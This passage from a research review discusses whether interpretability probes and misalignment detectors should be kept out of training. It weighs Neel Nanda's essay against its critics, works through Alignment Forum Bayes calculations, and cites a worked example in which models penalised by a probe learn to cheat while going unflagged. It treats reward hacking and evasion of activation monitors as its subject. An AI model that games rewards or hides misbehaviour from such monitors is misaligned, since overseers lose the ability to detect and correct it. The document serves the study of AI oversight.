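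A yes-or-no verdict on each run also discards information. Wong and colleagues count a run as reward hacking if hacking answers outnumber correct ones, or if correctness falls below half the starting rate. Under that rule, a policy that never cheated counted as a success even though its probe lost nearly half its recall. Reporting drift and recall for each seed would reveal such a run.

### Should some probes stay out of training?

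In his February 2026 essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda argues that researchers should study what happens when developers train on internals rather than rule the practice out in advance. All training optimises a proxy for what developers want, and he sees no obvious reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on internals. He also thinks training on internals could make some goals easier to specify, such as doing the right thing for the right reason.

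His critics want developers to keep using interpretability only to examine a model, never to train it, just as a test set is kept out of training. If training on behaviour only hides a problem, developers can still look for it in the model's written reasoning or its activations. If they have also trained on the activations, they may have nowhere left to look. The critics also worry that companies will adopt any useful method unless somebody has already proved that it hides problems.

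Nanda replies that interpretability includes many tools, so non-linear probes or other methods may still work if linear probes break. He also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as a test set. But he shares the concern that repeated refitting during training could make the property itself harder to probe.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an Alignment Forum essay, uses a numerical example to argue for keeping a test out of training. Suppose only 10% of training attempts produce an aligned model (one that pursues the goals its developers intend). A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, and a small change in weights can turn a fail into a pass. Training against the test would probably produce a model that passes but still has only a 10% chance of being aligned. If developers instead discard every model that fails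 and start again, half of the models that pass will be aligned, because aligned models that pass (0.1 × 0.9) are as common as misaligned ones that pass (0.9 × 0.1). Getting a pass would take 5.6 attempts on average.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply on the same forum, uses Bayes' rule to show that holding the test back isn't always better:

odds of alignment after a pass = [P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)] × odds before the test.

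Training on the test may reduce the ratio in brackets, but it may also raise the odds before the test. Suppose training made the test useless. It would still be better than holding the test back, which gives 50%, if it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, but not if it raised the share only to 20%.

The reply also questions the assumption that attempts are independent, since they all come from the same people and ideas. Suppose there is a 50% chance that 20% of attempts produce an aligned model and a 50% chance that none do. The average is still 10%. If developers keep trying until a model passes, that model has a 69% chance of being aligned in the first case and a 0% chance in the second. The overall chance is about 35%, below the essay's 50%.

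For probes, developers can measure the ratio in brackets before and after training. In the worked example, the held-out probe left 95% of honest answers and 20% of cheating answers unflagged before the penalised training, so the ratio was 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. Afterwards it missed half of the cheating answers. If its false-positive rate stayed the same, the ratio fell to 1.9, so an unflagged answer was still evidence of honesty, but much weaker evidence than before.

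The debate also depends on whether held-out and trained probes make the same mistakes. Of the 120 cheating answers in the example, the trained probe misses 102 and the held-out probe misses 60. If their errors were independent, they would miss 51 of the same answers. If they instead miss 58 of the same answers, the held-out probe catches 16 of the 18 answers that the trained probe catches, but only 44 of the 102 that it misses. Developers need the held-out probe for those 102 answers, and its recall on them is about 43%, lower than its overall recall of 50%.

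A direct experiment would take several detection methods, train against one, and measure how well the others catch the remaining misbehaviour. It would also include a control run with no detector in the reward. Wong and colleagues came close to this when they tested other judges and probes at other layers. The other judges lost much of their accuracy, while the probes' drift stayed mostly near the trained layer, so how well the other methods hold up may depend on whether the evasion is in the text or in the activations.

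The ETH Zurich and Tübingen study presents its results as evidence against a general ban, because new linear probes could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty after training. Wehner and Fritz also found that retrained probes recovered high accuracy, but they note that toxicity is easy to see in a model's output. Neither result fully resolves the critics' concerns, because retraining a probe requires labelled examples, and developers may have none of the behaviour they most want a held-out test to reveal.

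Keeping a measure out of training also takes care. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes training that accidentally put pressure on a model's written reasoning, and warns that the same can happen to other measures developers meant to hold out. Choosing between checkpoints by their held-out scores is a milder form of the same problem. A developer who does this needs to run the final test with a measure that played no part in the choice.
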